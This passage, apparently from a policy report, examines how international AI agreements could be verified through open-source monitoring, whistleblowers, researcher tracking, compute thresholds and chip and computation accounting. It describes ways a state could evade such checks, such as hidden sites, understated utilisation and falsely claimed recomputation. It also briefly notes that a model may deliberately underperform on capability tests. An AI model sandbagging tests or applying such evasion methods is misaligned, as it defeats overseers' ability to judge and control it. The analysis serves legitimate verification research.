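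OSIS tags each item with the country, the facility, the author or publisher, and the stage of nuclear fuel production it concerns. A machine-learning model also predicts how relevant the item is. An analyst responsible for that country then keeps or discards the item and corrects the tags, which takes five minutes to an hour a day. The IAEA uses the collection in its annual review of each state's nuclear programme.

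IAEA analysts mainly want to find out whether a state's declaration is complete. Parada, Martindale and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* that analysts search for scientific publications and compare them with the activities the state has declared. If a state declares no work on uranium enrichment but its engineers publish papers on centrifuge rotors, the IAEA has reason to question the state. Whereas Flerov noticed that expected papers were missing, IAEA analysts look for papers that don't fit the state's declaration.

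Parada and colleagues also note that the system's searches find only papers containing the chosen words, so an analyst's experience matters a great deal. Generative AI makes it easier to plant false information in open sources, which is one reason experts check each item before the IAEA combines it with inspection results.

Krawec, whose paper compares 24 of the IAEA's tools with possible equivalents for AI, proposes an "OSIS for AI", a public database of model announcements, research papers, company disclosures, conference proceedings, patent filings, social media posts and hardware shipping information. Tags would identify the country, company, model and chips. She rates its feasibility as high because independent researchers could build it without the consent of any state or developer, but she accepts that its coverage would be incomplete.

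The proposal looks sound as a cheap first step, but the database would be harder to use than the original. The IAEA can compare a paper with a state's declaration, but no state yet declares its AI work to an inspectorate. Nuclear keywords are also more selective, because few institutions have an innocent reason to study centrifuge rotors, while almost any university may publish on training language models. Making the database public would help researchers, but it would also let a state see what outsiders know about it.

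### Counting papers and following careers

Researchers already measure national AI programmes from public records, but the simplest measures, such as counts of publications and patents, are the least informative. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, China produced about 23% of the world's AI publications in 2023 and received about 70% of the AI patents granted. These figures cannot both be China's share of AI research, and the gap between them probably reflects how countries reward patents more than what their laboratories can do.

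Publication records can show where a lab's researchers trained and worked. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), by Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, traced the careers of more than 200 people credited on five DeepSeek papers, using OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research. More than half had studied and worked only in China. Nearly a quarter had spent time at American institutions, and most of these had returned to China. Researchers whose whole careers were in China would be the most difficult group for a foreign verifier, because no American university or visa office holds records about them.

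MacroPolo, a Chicago think tank, used papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, to map where top researchers work. Between 2019 and 2022, the share of the top fifth working in China rose from 11% to 28%, while the share working in the United States fell from 59% to 42%. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment followed up on 100 leading Chinese researchers who had been at American institutions in the 2019 data and found that 87 were still doing research in the United States. This shows that outsiders can track named specialists for years using only public sources.

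All these studies start from published papers with named authors, so they would miss students whom a state recruited before they had published anything. Travel records are also limited. In February 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. After such general advice, a researcher's absence from an American conference is weak evidence of what that person is working on.

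### Why silence and headcount say less than they did

Flerov's inference depended on researchers in his field normally publishing their work, but leading AI companies now keep much of their research private for commercial reasons. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the researchers also changed their questions and added companies, which may explain some of the drop.

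As a rough illustration, suppose a secret project recruits 200 of the 5,000 specialists, about the number of authors on DeepSeek's V3 report, and all of them stop publishing. If only 1% of the 5,000 would have stopped that year for ordinary reasons, about 250 people stop in total, and four in five of them work on the secret project. If 20% would have stopped anyway, because they joined companies that publish little, about 1,200 people stop, and only one in six works on it.

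A verifier can recover some of the signal by looking at groups. Thirty people from one institute who stop publishing in the same month are more suspicious than thirty scattered individuals who stop. The developer's earlier publishing habits also matter. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi were still publishing reports with long author lists in 2025, so it would mean more if one of them suddenly stopped than if a company that never published such lists continued not to.

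Staff numbers are also becoming a less reliable guide to what a laboratory can produce. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed, and models have become much better at programming since then. The 722 mathematical manuscripts from OpenAI's unreleased model are a more extreme case, since that many would once have suggested a large department. But OpenAI still needed people to choose the problems and check the answers, and mathematics is easier to hand over to AI than running a frontier training project.

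Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain involved even if AI replaces the engineers. People would still have to lead the organisation, build and maintain the data centres, and perhaps oversee the AI systems. A verifier who can no longer learn much from researchers' careers would have more reason to pay attention to electricians and cooling technicians.

### What insiders can tell

Insiders gave the Soviet Union much more information than the journals did. In 1941 Peierls recruited the refugee physicist Klaus Fuchs to the British bomb project. Fuchs later worked at Los Alamos and passed details of the bomb's design to the Soviets.

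Baker and colleagues want to give employees a lawful and much narrower way to report violations. The inspected state would regularly send relevant staff to a building that the verifier controls, since ordinary secure messaging would not be enough if the state filmed its employees or tampered with their computers. All visits would be the same length, so nobody could tell who had reported something.

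Employees may also have useful information without knowing that anything is wrong. In the building, an employee could read the parts of the employer's declaration about their own work, on a computer whose screen neither side's representatives can see. An engineer who spent March on a training run would notice if the declaration said that the chips had been serving customers that month. To prevent spying, the two sides would agree beforehand which questions the verifier may ask, and staff could tell their employer if the verifier asked any others.

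The strength of this method depends on how many people know, and the arithmetic is the same as for sampling chips. If each of the 287 contributors on OpenAI's GPT-4 list had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would report it would be 94%. If automation cut the team to 30, it would be 26%. If the team stayed at 287 but the state chose people loyal enough that each had a 0.1% chance of reporting, it would be 25%. Cutting each person's chance of reporting tenfold thus protects a secret about as much as cutting the team tenfold. The real chances are unknown, and colleagues who fear the same punishment do not decide independently.

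Building and running a hidden data centre involves more people than training a model in it. Baker and colleagues list construction workers, security guards, suppliers, and finance and legal staff among those who would have something to report. A state that tried to defeat the security features in its chips would need rarer specialists. One academic they interviewed estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students. A verifier might be able to identify most of the leading researchers and offer each a chance to talk.

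Unlike whistleblower programmes, interviews may reveal violations even when people mean to keep quiet, because their accounts may contradict one another. Baker and colleagues think better lie detectors would help but advise against developing them because governments could abuse them. They also consider what happens if AI systems replace most engineers. An agreement could require developers to train these systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A developer that wanted to cheat would then need somebody to remove this behaviour first, and that person would be a potential witness.

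Rewards could encourage people to come forward. Baker and colleagues cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which awarded about $600 million to whistleblowers in 2023 and pays 10–30% of the fines a tip leads to. Rewards also encourage false accusations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only after someone independently confirms the claim. Scher and colleagues warn that payments across borders may look like bribing citizens to betray their country.

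Their draft treaty relies more on protecting whistleblowers. It would cancel any secrecy contract that forbids reporting a violation and treat retaliation as a breach. Member states would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. There are small precedents, such as a 1992 American law that offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. The IAEA's own safeguards system does not explicitly protect informants.

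### Monitoring researchers' jobs

Scher and colleagues go further than asking for volunteers. They propose a treaty banning research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. A researcher could do some of that work with few chips or none, which leaves inspectors almost nothing to check except the people. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who used to work on the banned subjects or now work on closely related ones, and an international body would monitor their employment. Auditors could also work inside high-risk organisations, including former AI laboratories.

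The model for monitoring job changes is the International Science and Technology Center, which several governments set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. It offered them an income, which is a less coercive reason to stay in touch than a legal duty to report a change of employer.

The treaty would allow a researcher's home state to oversee the interviews to prevent misconduct, but few people will admit to a secret project in front of the government that runs it. The private visits that Baker and colleagues propose avoid this problem. Scher's team accepts that small groups pursuing other approaches to AI on ordinary computers might escape notice.

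Many scientists would object to the ban itself. In the United States, the closest precedent is the rule that information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen. The courts have never settled whether this rule violates the constitutional right to free speech. The government dropped its 1979 case against The Progressive, a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works, before the Supreme Court could rule.

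Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research, and they would exempt applications such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery. Their case for restricting it anyway rests on an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and would no longer need their treaty's approval. To keep the limits working, governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider worse for liberty than restricting a few thousand specialists. This argument is strong for anyone who already accepts limits on training, but it gives others a reason to doubt that such limits can last.

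A second objection is that a register of researchers, their jobs and their contacts would be useful to an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the danger but argue that the present course is worse, because whoever first controlled a superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people, could hold unrivalled power. They propose multilateral control, narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards, but these do little for a scientist whose government ignores them. Their comparison also depends on superintelligence being near.

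Democracies have misused this kind of scrutiny too. From 2018 to 2022, the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage that critics accused of casting suspicion on scientists of Chinese descent. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of about 1,300 such scientists in the United States, in which 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers. A treaty could reduce this risk by choosing whom to scrutinise based on their work, regardless of nationality, and by applying the same rules in both countries. Some researchers might still leave their names off papers, which would make the register harder to keep.

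## Are the stages that matter most for dangerous capability the hardest to observe?

Scher and colleagues want officials to follow researchers' careers because a better algorithm leaves few other traces. Such an algorithm can improve a model as much as a larger data centre can. A large data centre is much easier to find, but its size gives only a rough idea of what the models inside can do. If the other layers follow the same pattern, verifiers will learn least about dangerous capability from the layers that are easiest to observe.

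### Ranking the layers

To answer this question, we can rank the stages in two ways. The first ranking is by how well complete knowledge of each stage would predict a system's dangerous abilities, such as breaking into secure networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. The second is by how much a rival government could observe without cooperation, using satellites, public records and products on sale. The answer is yes if the second ranking roughly reverses the first. Both rankings ignore spies and defectors, because nobody outside the intelligence services can estimate how often they succeed.

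No published work rates every layer on both scales, so the ratings below are this reference's own. Algorithms get a row even though they are not one of the seven layers, and deployments get two rows.

| Layer | Observable without cooperation | Predicts dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Medium: chipmakers' accounts give rough totals, but many smuggled chips have no known owner | Low: the stock limits what a state could train, but most of it may be serving customers |
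| Facilities | High above about 10 MW, low below: large cooling plants are visible from orbit | Low: size limits the computing on site but does not reveal its purpose |
| Training runs | Low: detecting the rhythm of training takes a meter at the site | Medium: total computation separates large runs from small ones, but not good methods from poor ones |
| Data | Low: outsiders see some purchases, but not what the developer trained on | Medium: specialised data point to particular skills, while general data do not |
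| Algorithms | Low: ideas travel in people's heads and in private documents | Medium: they determine what a given amount of computation achieves, so they predict little without it |
| Weights | Low: the file fits on a drive | High: anyone who has them can run the model and test it |
| Internal deployments | Low: the load looks like any other inference | High: they show what the model achieves in real work, often without public safeguards |
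| Public deployments | High: anyone can buy access | High for the model on sale: customers can test it, although safeguards hide some abilities |
| Capabilities | Low for unreleased models: outsiders see only what the developer publishes | Not applicable: this is what the other layers are meant to predict |

The claim is mostly right. Of the three rows rated high as predictors, two are rated low for visibility. However, the rows fall into two groups instead of becoming steadily less visible as their predictive value rises. Chips and large buildings are visible, and almost everything else is not, whether it is a moderate or a very good predictor.

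The layers nearest to a finished system are the hardest to observe because they consist of information, which is small and easy to copy. The clearest example is the weights, which contain the result of the developer's work.

The same pattern appears in training data, where the most revealing part is also the smallest. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, studies how well states can tell civilian from military uses of large AI models. He points out that an inspector would learn more about a developer's purpose from the data used for fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a general model to a particular job, than from pre-training data, which are huge and general. Fine-tuning needs far less data than pre-training and is cheap, so a developer could quickly adapt a model pre-trained for civilian use to military use.

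Public deployments are the exception, since a rival government can buy access and spend months testing the model. But such testing doesn't cover any better models that the developer has not released.

How much that omission matters depends on how long developers keep their best models to themselves. In their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe assume that breakthroughs will be relatively visible to other companies and governments, because private companies lead the field and have strong economic reasons to publicise their progress. OpenAI's mathematical results in 2026 fit that assumption, but other governments learned about the prototype behind the attack on Hugging Face only because it had harmed another company.

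In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the uncertainty is the main danger, because states that cannot tell how close their rivals are to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) may miscalculate. She therefore thinks a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage disagrees because he expects haste to make developers cut corners on safety. If Kreps is right, the difficulty of observing weights and internal deployments matters even to states that never sign an agreement.

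### How well does compute predict capability?

Nearly every draft agreement sets its limits in total training compute, which is rated only a medium predictor in the table. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best-known case for this measure in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), just after American and European rules introduced such thresholds and before developers began putting large amounts of compute into post-training.

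Their case starts from *scaling laws*, the finding that a model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers use more computation. In a common form:

error = E + A × C⁻ᵏ

Here C is the training compute, E is the error that no model could avoid, and A and k are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. The 2022 study of the Chinchilla model implies that k is about 0.15 if the developer balances model size and the amount of data well. Ten times as much compute then removes about 30% of the avoidable error.

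Heim and Koessler add that compute has a practical advantage, since developers can estimate it before training begins but can test a model only once it exists. They still call compute an imperfect proxy for risk and recommend it only as a first filter. A developer above the threshold would have to notify the regulator and test the model, and the results would help determine what safeguards it needs. This is a good argument for a threshold that triggers a closer look, but a weaker one for a ban, which has no second stage to correct the filter's mistakes.

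A model's average error in predicting text does not show which particular skills it has learned. Hickey notes that scaling laws let people anticipate general improvement, but progress in a specific field remains hard to predict. A model that predicts text slightly better might or might not have learned to find security holes.

Developers can also build a stronger model with less compute. Epoch AI found that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, a weaker model released six months earlier. OpenAI had learned to get more from post-training and applied the new methods to a smaller model. Ranking the two models by training compute would therefore have put the weaker one first. Epoch AI expected this to be temporary, since developers would go on to combine the new methods with larger runs.

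Training compute is a worse guide to capability when the models being compared were released several years apart. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, released two years later, took about a quarter as much and does considerably better on tests of science and programming.

Specialised data further weaken the link between training compute and dangerous capability. An American executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but set the threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Its drafters evidently thought that a small model could be dangerous if trained on the right data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

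Compute remains useful for coarse distinctions. A developer limited to 10²² FLOP is very unlikely to match GPT-5 with 2025 methods, because GPT-5 used thousands of times as much. But compute is a poor guide to which of two models is more dangerous if they differ in compute by only a factor of five, come from different years or were trained on different kinds of data.

### What progress does to the size of a run

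If better methods reach the same ability with less computation, the data centre that a verifier has to find also shrinks. With a yearly improvement factor *g*, a run that needs C FLOP today will need C ÷ *g*ᵗ after *t* years. Take the run from the opening section, 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100s for 29 days, which draws about 130 MW. At a factor of three a year, after two years:

10²⁶ FLOP ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

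130 MW ÷ 3² ≈ 14 MW

On the same schedule, the run would need about 11,000 chips, and satellites would probably still find the site. At a factor of six a year, it would need about 2,800 chips and 3.6 MW, well below the size that satellites reliably detect.

Published estimates of the yearly factor differ considerably. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved every 16 months. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) put the halving time for language models at about eight months, with a 95% range of five to 14 months. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed that the factor had reached about four. The table applies these estimates to the 130 MW run.

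| Estimate | Yearly factor | Power needed after two years | Time until the run needs less than 10 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7 | 46 MW | 4.9 years |
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 1.8 | 40 MW | 4.3 years |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 2.8 | 16 MW | 2.5 years |
| Scher and colleagues | 3 | 14 MW | 2.3 years |
| Amodei | 4 | 8 MW | 1.9 years |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5.3 | 4.7 MW | 1.5 years |
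| Illustrative faster rate | 6 | 3.6 MW | 1.4 years |

The run therefore disappears from view after about a year and a half to five years. A factor of six is just outside the range that Ho and colleagues found.

None of these estimates measured dangerous abilities. The two academic studies used standard tests of image recognition and text prediction, and Amodei offered a guess. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect slower progress for small developers. Its experiments suggest that much of the past gain came from the switch to transformers, the design behind today's language models, and that the advantage of transformers grows with the size of the training run. A secret project with 3,000 chips might therefore gain less than the table implies. But these studies mostly leave out the gains from better post-training.

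More efficient chips would lower the power further. Epoch AI has estimated that leading AI chips do about 40% more computing per watt each year, or roughly twice as much after two years. The Blackwell generation, which arrived about two years after the H100, improved somewhat less. A Blackwell does about 2.5 times the work of an H100 for 1.7 times the power, or about 1.5 times the work per watt. A further gain of 1.5 to 2 times would cut the 14 MW site to between 7 and 10 MW, and the 3.6 MW site to about 2 MW. But a secret project would benefit only if it could obtain the newer chips, and an agreement that kept new chips under control would prevent that.

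A developer who stretched the 14 MW run from one month to six would need only 2.4 MW, so even the slower estimates are not very reassuring for a verifier.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that progress is likely to make the search for hidden sites fail before other parts of enforcement do. Monitoring chips at known sites should hold up better because inspectors watch each chip individually, but it will cost more as more parties become able to break the rules. Control over new chips could also weaken, since a secret factory could make simpler chips that were good enough. They expect such a factory to remain easier to find than the data centres it would supply.

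Whether this makes the most dangerous projects invisible depends on who reaches a dangerous ability first. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that better methods also help the developers with the most chips, who can use those methods to develop more advanced abilities. New abilities will therefore tend to appear first at the largest sites, which satellites can find. Smaller projects are likely to reach the same abilities later, at sites that are harder to see, so other states may get some warning before a dangerous ability spreads, if the first developer does not hide it.

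Better algorithms also make a fixed limit less strict over time. The article in War on the Rocks treats this as a separate problem from hidden clusters and split runs. Even inspectors who found and measured every run in the world would miss a dangerous model trained within the limit.

### Vaynman and Volpe's two dimensions

Poor visibility is only one reason a technology can be hard to control. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe use two dimensions to explain why states have managed to limit some technologies with civilian uses but not others.

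*Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on whether the military and civilian versions look different, whether producers develop them separately, whether armies deploy them in distinctive ways, and how fast someone could convert one into the other. When the two uses are hard to tell apart, verifiers need more intrusive inspections to catch cheating.

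*Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. It tends to rise as the technology gets cheaper. If integration is high, each inspection exposes more secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement.

Vaynman and Volpe rated 24 weapons technologies on both dimensions and compared the ratings with the history of arms control. The table gives some of their examples and adds AI. The AI placements are original to this report, except where they follow Hickey's ratings, described below.

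| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range ballistic missiles. For AI, narrow models inside specialised weapons. | Warships and aircraft. For AI, general models built into military vehicles. |
| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology. For AI, a data centre that does nothing but declared training runs. | Drones, cyber weapons and space systems. For AI, data, algorithms, weights, most deployments and general capabilities, and usually chips and facilities. |

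States have reached agreements on technologies in three of the four cells. For missiles, they could choose from many verification methods. They accepted intrusive nuclear inspections because a visit to a reactor reveals little about the rest of a country's forces. For ships and aircraft, they limited what inspectors could see, but verification did not require seeing much. In the last cell, which Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", a verifier needs a lot of access, and granting it is too risky for states. States failed to reach agreements on almost every technology in that cell.

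Hickey rated distinguishability, the first dimension, as very low for algorithms, low for data, low to medium for compute, medium for software and high for hardware such as weapons. He expects the distinguishability of general abilities to fall as models become more general. Compute is slightly more distinguishable than the other inputs, partly because military equipment in the field tends to need durable, secure chips rather than the fastest ones. But the military can use off-the-shelf chips for research or to analyse intelligence.

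Hardware rates highest because its limits are physical. Hickey gives the example of Aegis, an American missile defence system that can intercept short- and medium-range missiles but would do poorly against longer-range ones. In 2009 Vladimir Putin supported deploying it in the Black Sea because it posed little threat to Russia's missiles. A general AI model might learn to track missiles of any range, so its owner could not reassure a rival this way.

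Hickey also finds that the inputs to a model are generally the hardest to distinguish as military or civilian, but the least threatening militarily. This is compatible with the ranking of layers above because the two scales measure different things. A weapon is easy to recognise as military, while a commercial data centre is easy to see from orbit, but nobody can tell from there whether it is working for an army.

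This difference matters for compute agreements, because most drafts do not distinguish between military and civilian use. A ban on training above 10²⁷ FLOP applies equally to a drug company and an army, so an inspector has to establish the size of the run but not its purpose. That removes much of the distinguishability problem. Integration remains a problem, because the same cluster may serve customers, intelligence analysts and weapons designers. The article in War on the Rocks therefore places frontier compute between missile silos, which are easy to recognise, and biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents.

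In their 2025 chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe put AI as a whole in the dead zone and reject proposals for an "IAEA for AI". They argue that verifying large models would probably mean revealing algorithms, training data and how the state uses them. Hash-based methods are meant to avoid this. If they worked against a determined state, the argument for the dead zone would be much weaker, but nobody has tested them against one. Integration is also partly a choice. A state could move its largest training runs to separate buildings with no military work, which would bring compute closer to the nuclear cell but leave some chips idle.

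Vaynman and Volpe propose instead that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to agree on standards that make military AI recognisable, such as watermarks or distinct hardware. They expect companies to join because governments would pay more for compliant products and shut non-compliant ones out of valuable markets. This might help with autonomous weapons, but it would do little about a civilian model that could help someone make a pathogen, since that model would be dangerous even without military use.

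### Counting objects and judging abilities

Chips have another advantage over capabilities as a verification target. Rost points out that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges, measure isotope ratios and look for traces of nuclear material without being as capable as the people they inspect. He argues that people testing an AI system's abilities, by contrast, have to understand what the system is doing. He cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which has reported that models can complete security tasks that call for more than ten years of professional experience. As models improve, fewer people will be able to judge them.

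Testers who lack a dangerous ability can still show that a model has it, because checking a result is often easier than producing it. A computer can confirm a mathematical proof that no tester could have found, and a tester can see that a model has broken into a system without knowing how to do it.

It is difficult to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. A failed test might mean that the model cannot do the task, that the testers prompted it poorly, or that the model deliberately underperformed. To rule out the last two, testers would have to be at least as good at drawing out the model's capabilities as anyone who might misuse it. Under a ban on dangerous capabilities, a complying state would have to show that its models lack them.

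Verifiers have to choose between evidence that is easy to check but becomes less informative about capability as methods improve, and evidence that stays informative but becomes harder to check. An inspector will be able to count 10,000 H100s in four years as easily as today. But if training methods become three times as efficient each year, those chips will be able to train a model that would take 810,000 H100s today.

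## Can declarations about chips, power and computation be checked against one another?

A correct count of 10,000 H100s does not prove that the owner has only those 10,000, or that the chips did only the work the owner reported. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem with plutonium, and they deal with it by comparing the amount a site should hold according to its records with the amount they measure there. The same method could test declarations about chips and computation.

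### Balancing the books for plutonium

Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea (2020), in *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism*, trace the method to the bilateral deals that preceded the IAEA. Exporting countries first sent inspectors to see how buyers used the nuclear material, and later audited the buyers' accounts and took samples.

The IAEA (2022) describes today's version in its *Safeguards Glossary*. An operator divides its plant into *material balance areas*, in each of which it can measure whatever enters, leaves or stays. It records every transfer and from time to time measures everything inside. Then it closes the balance:

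material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − measured closing stock

Suppose an area starts with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 700 kg and ships out 650 kg. It should now hold 250 kg. If the operator measures 246 kg, 4 kg are unaccounted for.

How serious a discrepancy is depends on the kind of plant. According to a glossary on a US Department of Energy site, it should be zero in an area that handles separate items, and anything else points to a problem such as an accounting mistake. Some discrepancy is normal in an area that handles powders or liquids, because nobody can measure them exactly, so inspectors compare it with the error they would expect from honest measurements.

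At a reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent reactor fuel to extract the plutonium, the expected error is about 1% of the plutonium handled. Japan's Rokkasho plant is designed to separate roughly 8 tonnes a year, and the IAEA treats 8 kg as enough for one bomb. Then:

1% × 8,000 kg = 80 kg

80 kg ÷ 8 kg per bomb = 10 bombs

The accounts of a plant this size could therefore easily be off by ten bombs' worth at the end of a year, even if nothing was stolen. For inspectors to have a 95% chance of noticing a theft, with false alarms in no more than 5% of years without one, the missing amount has to be about 3.3 times the expected error, or 33 bombs' worth.

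The IAEA's remedies include closing the balance more often and using cameras and seals alongside the accounts. About 670 kg would pass through such a plant in a month, so a monthly error of 1% would be under 7 kg, less than a bomb requires. But monthly balances are less effective against an operator who takes a little each month, especially if a badly calibrated instrument is always wrong in the same direction.

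### A balance of chips

Chips can be counted one by one, so the records for a single data centre should match the inspectors' count exactly. If the state that declared 20,000 H100s receives 4,000 more during the year, sells 1,000 and returns 90 failed ones to Nvidia, it should have 22,910. If inspectors find 22,900, ten chips are missing, and measurement error cannot explain the difference.

Krawec proposes that data centre operators declare their chips, servers, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment in a confidential "Hardware Inventory Report", modelled on the itemised lists that states send to the IAEA. She rates its feasibility as low for now, because no international body has the power to demand one.

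The closest thing to a worldwide balance is a census by Epoch AI, which Koopmanschap and Barten cite. It covers 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to an owner and identified the facilities housing 15% of the total, or about three million. A verifier using the census would therefore lack an owner for 4.5 million chips and a location for about 17 million.

Not all of the 4.5 million chips are suspicious. About 1.1 million went to Chinese owners that Epoch AI did not name individually, and 3.4 million went to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown ones. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the source of the census, does not count smuggled chips in its Chinese total, so the roughly 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled to China are presumably counted among the other owners.

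*AI Chip Owners* counts in H100-equivalents, so the 20.2 million is probably a measure of computing power, not the number of devices an inspector would find. One per cent of it is about 200,000 H100s, or only about 80,000 of Nvidia's newer B300s. At the speed assumed in the opening section, that 1% could reach 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest threshold among the proposed bans, in under five months. An inspectorate that accounted for 99% of the world's chips could therefore still miss enough of them to exceed the limit in every draft agreement.

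Delays between sale and use cause much larger gaps than 1%. Epoch AI generally counts a chip when the vendor delivers it to its immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. It estimated that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025 but, assuming a one-quarter delay, only 16 million were running. The difference of four million equals 400 of our hidden clusters, but it could arise without anyone diverting a chip. A usable balance would have to list chips in transit separately, with somebody responsible for counting them.

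The figures have also gone out of date quickly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If companies sold four million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, that growth implies about 19 million more in the next three quarters, and a total of roughly 40 million by the end of September 2026. One per cent of that would be 400,000. Epoch AI's map of data centres had reached 46% coverage by early December. Even at that coverage, something like 20 million H100-equivalents are in buildings missing from the map, as many as companies had sold in total a year earlier.

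A few companies own most of the world's AI chips, which makes a chip balance more practical. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Auditors could cover most chips by working with these five companies. The other 29% came to nearly six million H100-equivalents, and a state that wanted chips to hide would look for them in this remainder.

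### A balance of computation

Unused chip time cannot be stored, so a balance of computation has no opening or closing stock. The verifier compares what the chips did over a period with what the operator declares. Baker and colleagues call this *compute accounting*. If the declared work makes up nearly all of the chips' use, little computation is left that could have gone to a secret training run.

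"Nearly all" has to mean very nearly all at a large site. By the opening section's arithmetic, 100,000 H100s perform about 10²⁶ FLOP in 30 days, so a 5% gap is:

5% × 10²⁶ FLOP = 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

An unexplained 5% could therefore be enough for five training runs at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. At a site with about 19,000 H100s, a 5% gap would be enough for one such run each month, so that margin is too wide even for the state with 20,000.

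Accounting for 95% of the work is difficult because nobody can directly read how fast a chip has been computing. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work and the skill of the engineers. Speed also depends on the number format. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic as 1,979 trillion operations a second. If its chips ran at that speed without any waiting, the same site would perform about 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 30 days, five times the estimate above.

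Baker and colleagues describe three ways around this. The simplest is to measure time. Electricity meters on the servers show how many hours the chips were active, here up to 72 million chip-hours, and the verifier compares this with the time the declared work should have taken. Suppose the verifier assumes 40% utilisation, and the declared work exactly fills the month at that rate. If the operator's engineers have secretly reached 50%, they finish with 14 million chip-hours left over, enough for a hidden run of about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the verifier assumes 50% and an honest operator manages only 40%, a fifth of the operator's chip-hours look unexplained.

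Baker and colleagues would assume a speed that good engineers reach in practice, to avoid accusing honest operators, and would offer technical help to those who fall short. They acknowledge that this help would transfer technology to a rival, but they expect the gains to be limited because training runs commonly reach around 50% of the chips' maximum speed already.

The second method estimates operations from electricity, by multiplying the power each chip draws by the operations it performs per watt. Operations per watt vary with the type of work, the clock speed and the temperature. When Meta trained Llama 3, throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day. At our site, that variation would amount to 1–2 × 10²⁴ FLOP a month, at least as much as the strictest ban allows for a whole run.

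Different declarations can also fit the same power readings. Suppose two servers each use the same power for either of two jobs. The first can do 100 units of job A or 200 of job B, and the second can do 200 of A or 100 of B. An operator could declare 100 units of each job, as if each server had done the job it does less efficiently, while doing 200 of each and hiding half the work. Baker and colleagues would counter this by accepting only declarations in which the machines are used about as efficiently as possible.

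The third method uses sensors, like the current probes described earlier, to match each chip-hour to the pattern of power or network traffic expected from a declared job. It could catch an operator that had found a faster way to do the declared work, because the faster version might produce a different pattern. However, Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might complete a job in fewer hours without changing its pattern, and nobody has established how hard that would be.

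### Operations that chips repeat

A perfect count of operations would not match an honest declaration, because chips do some calculations twice. To calculate the updates to a model's weights, a chip needs intermediate results from earlier in the same training step. Developers often discard these results and recalculate them, because fetching them from memory can be slower. *Model FLOP* counts each distinct operation once, while *hardware FLOP* counts every operation the chip performed.

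Suppose a developer declares 10²⁶ model FLOP, but its chips performed 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. The extra 2 × 10²⁵ operations may all be repeated work. A dishonest developer, however, could store its intermediate results, claim to have recalculated them, and use the extra operations to train another model with twenty times as much computation as the strictest ban allows.

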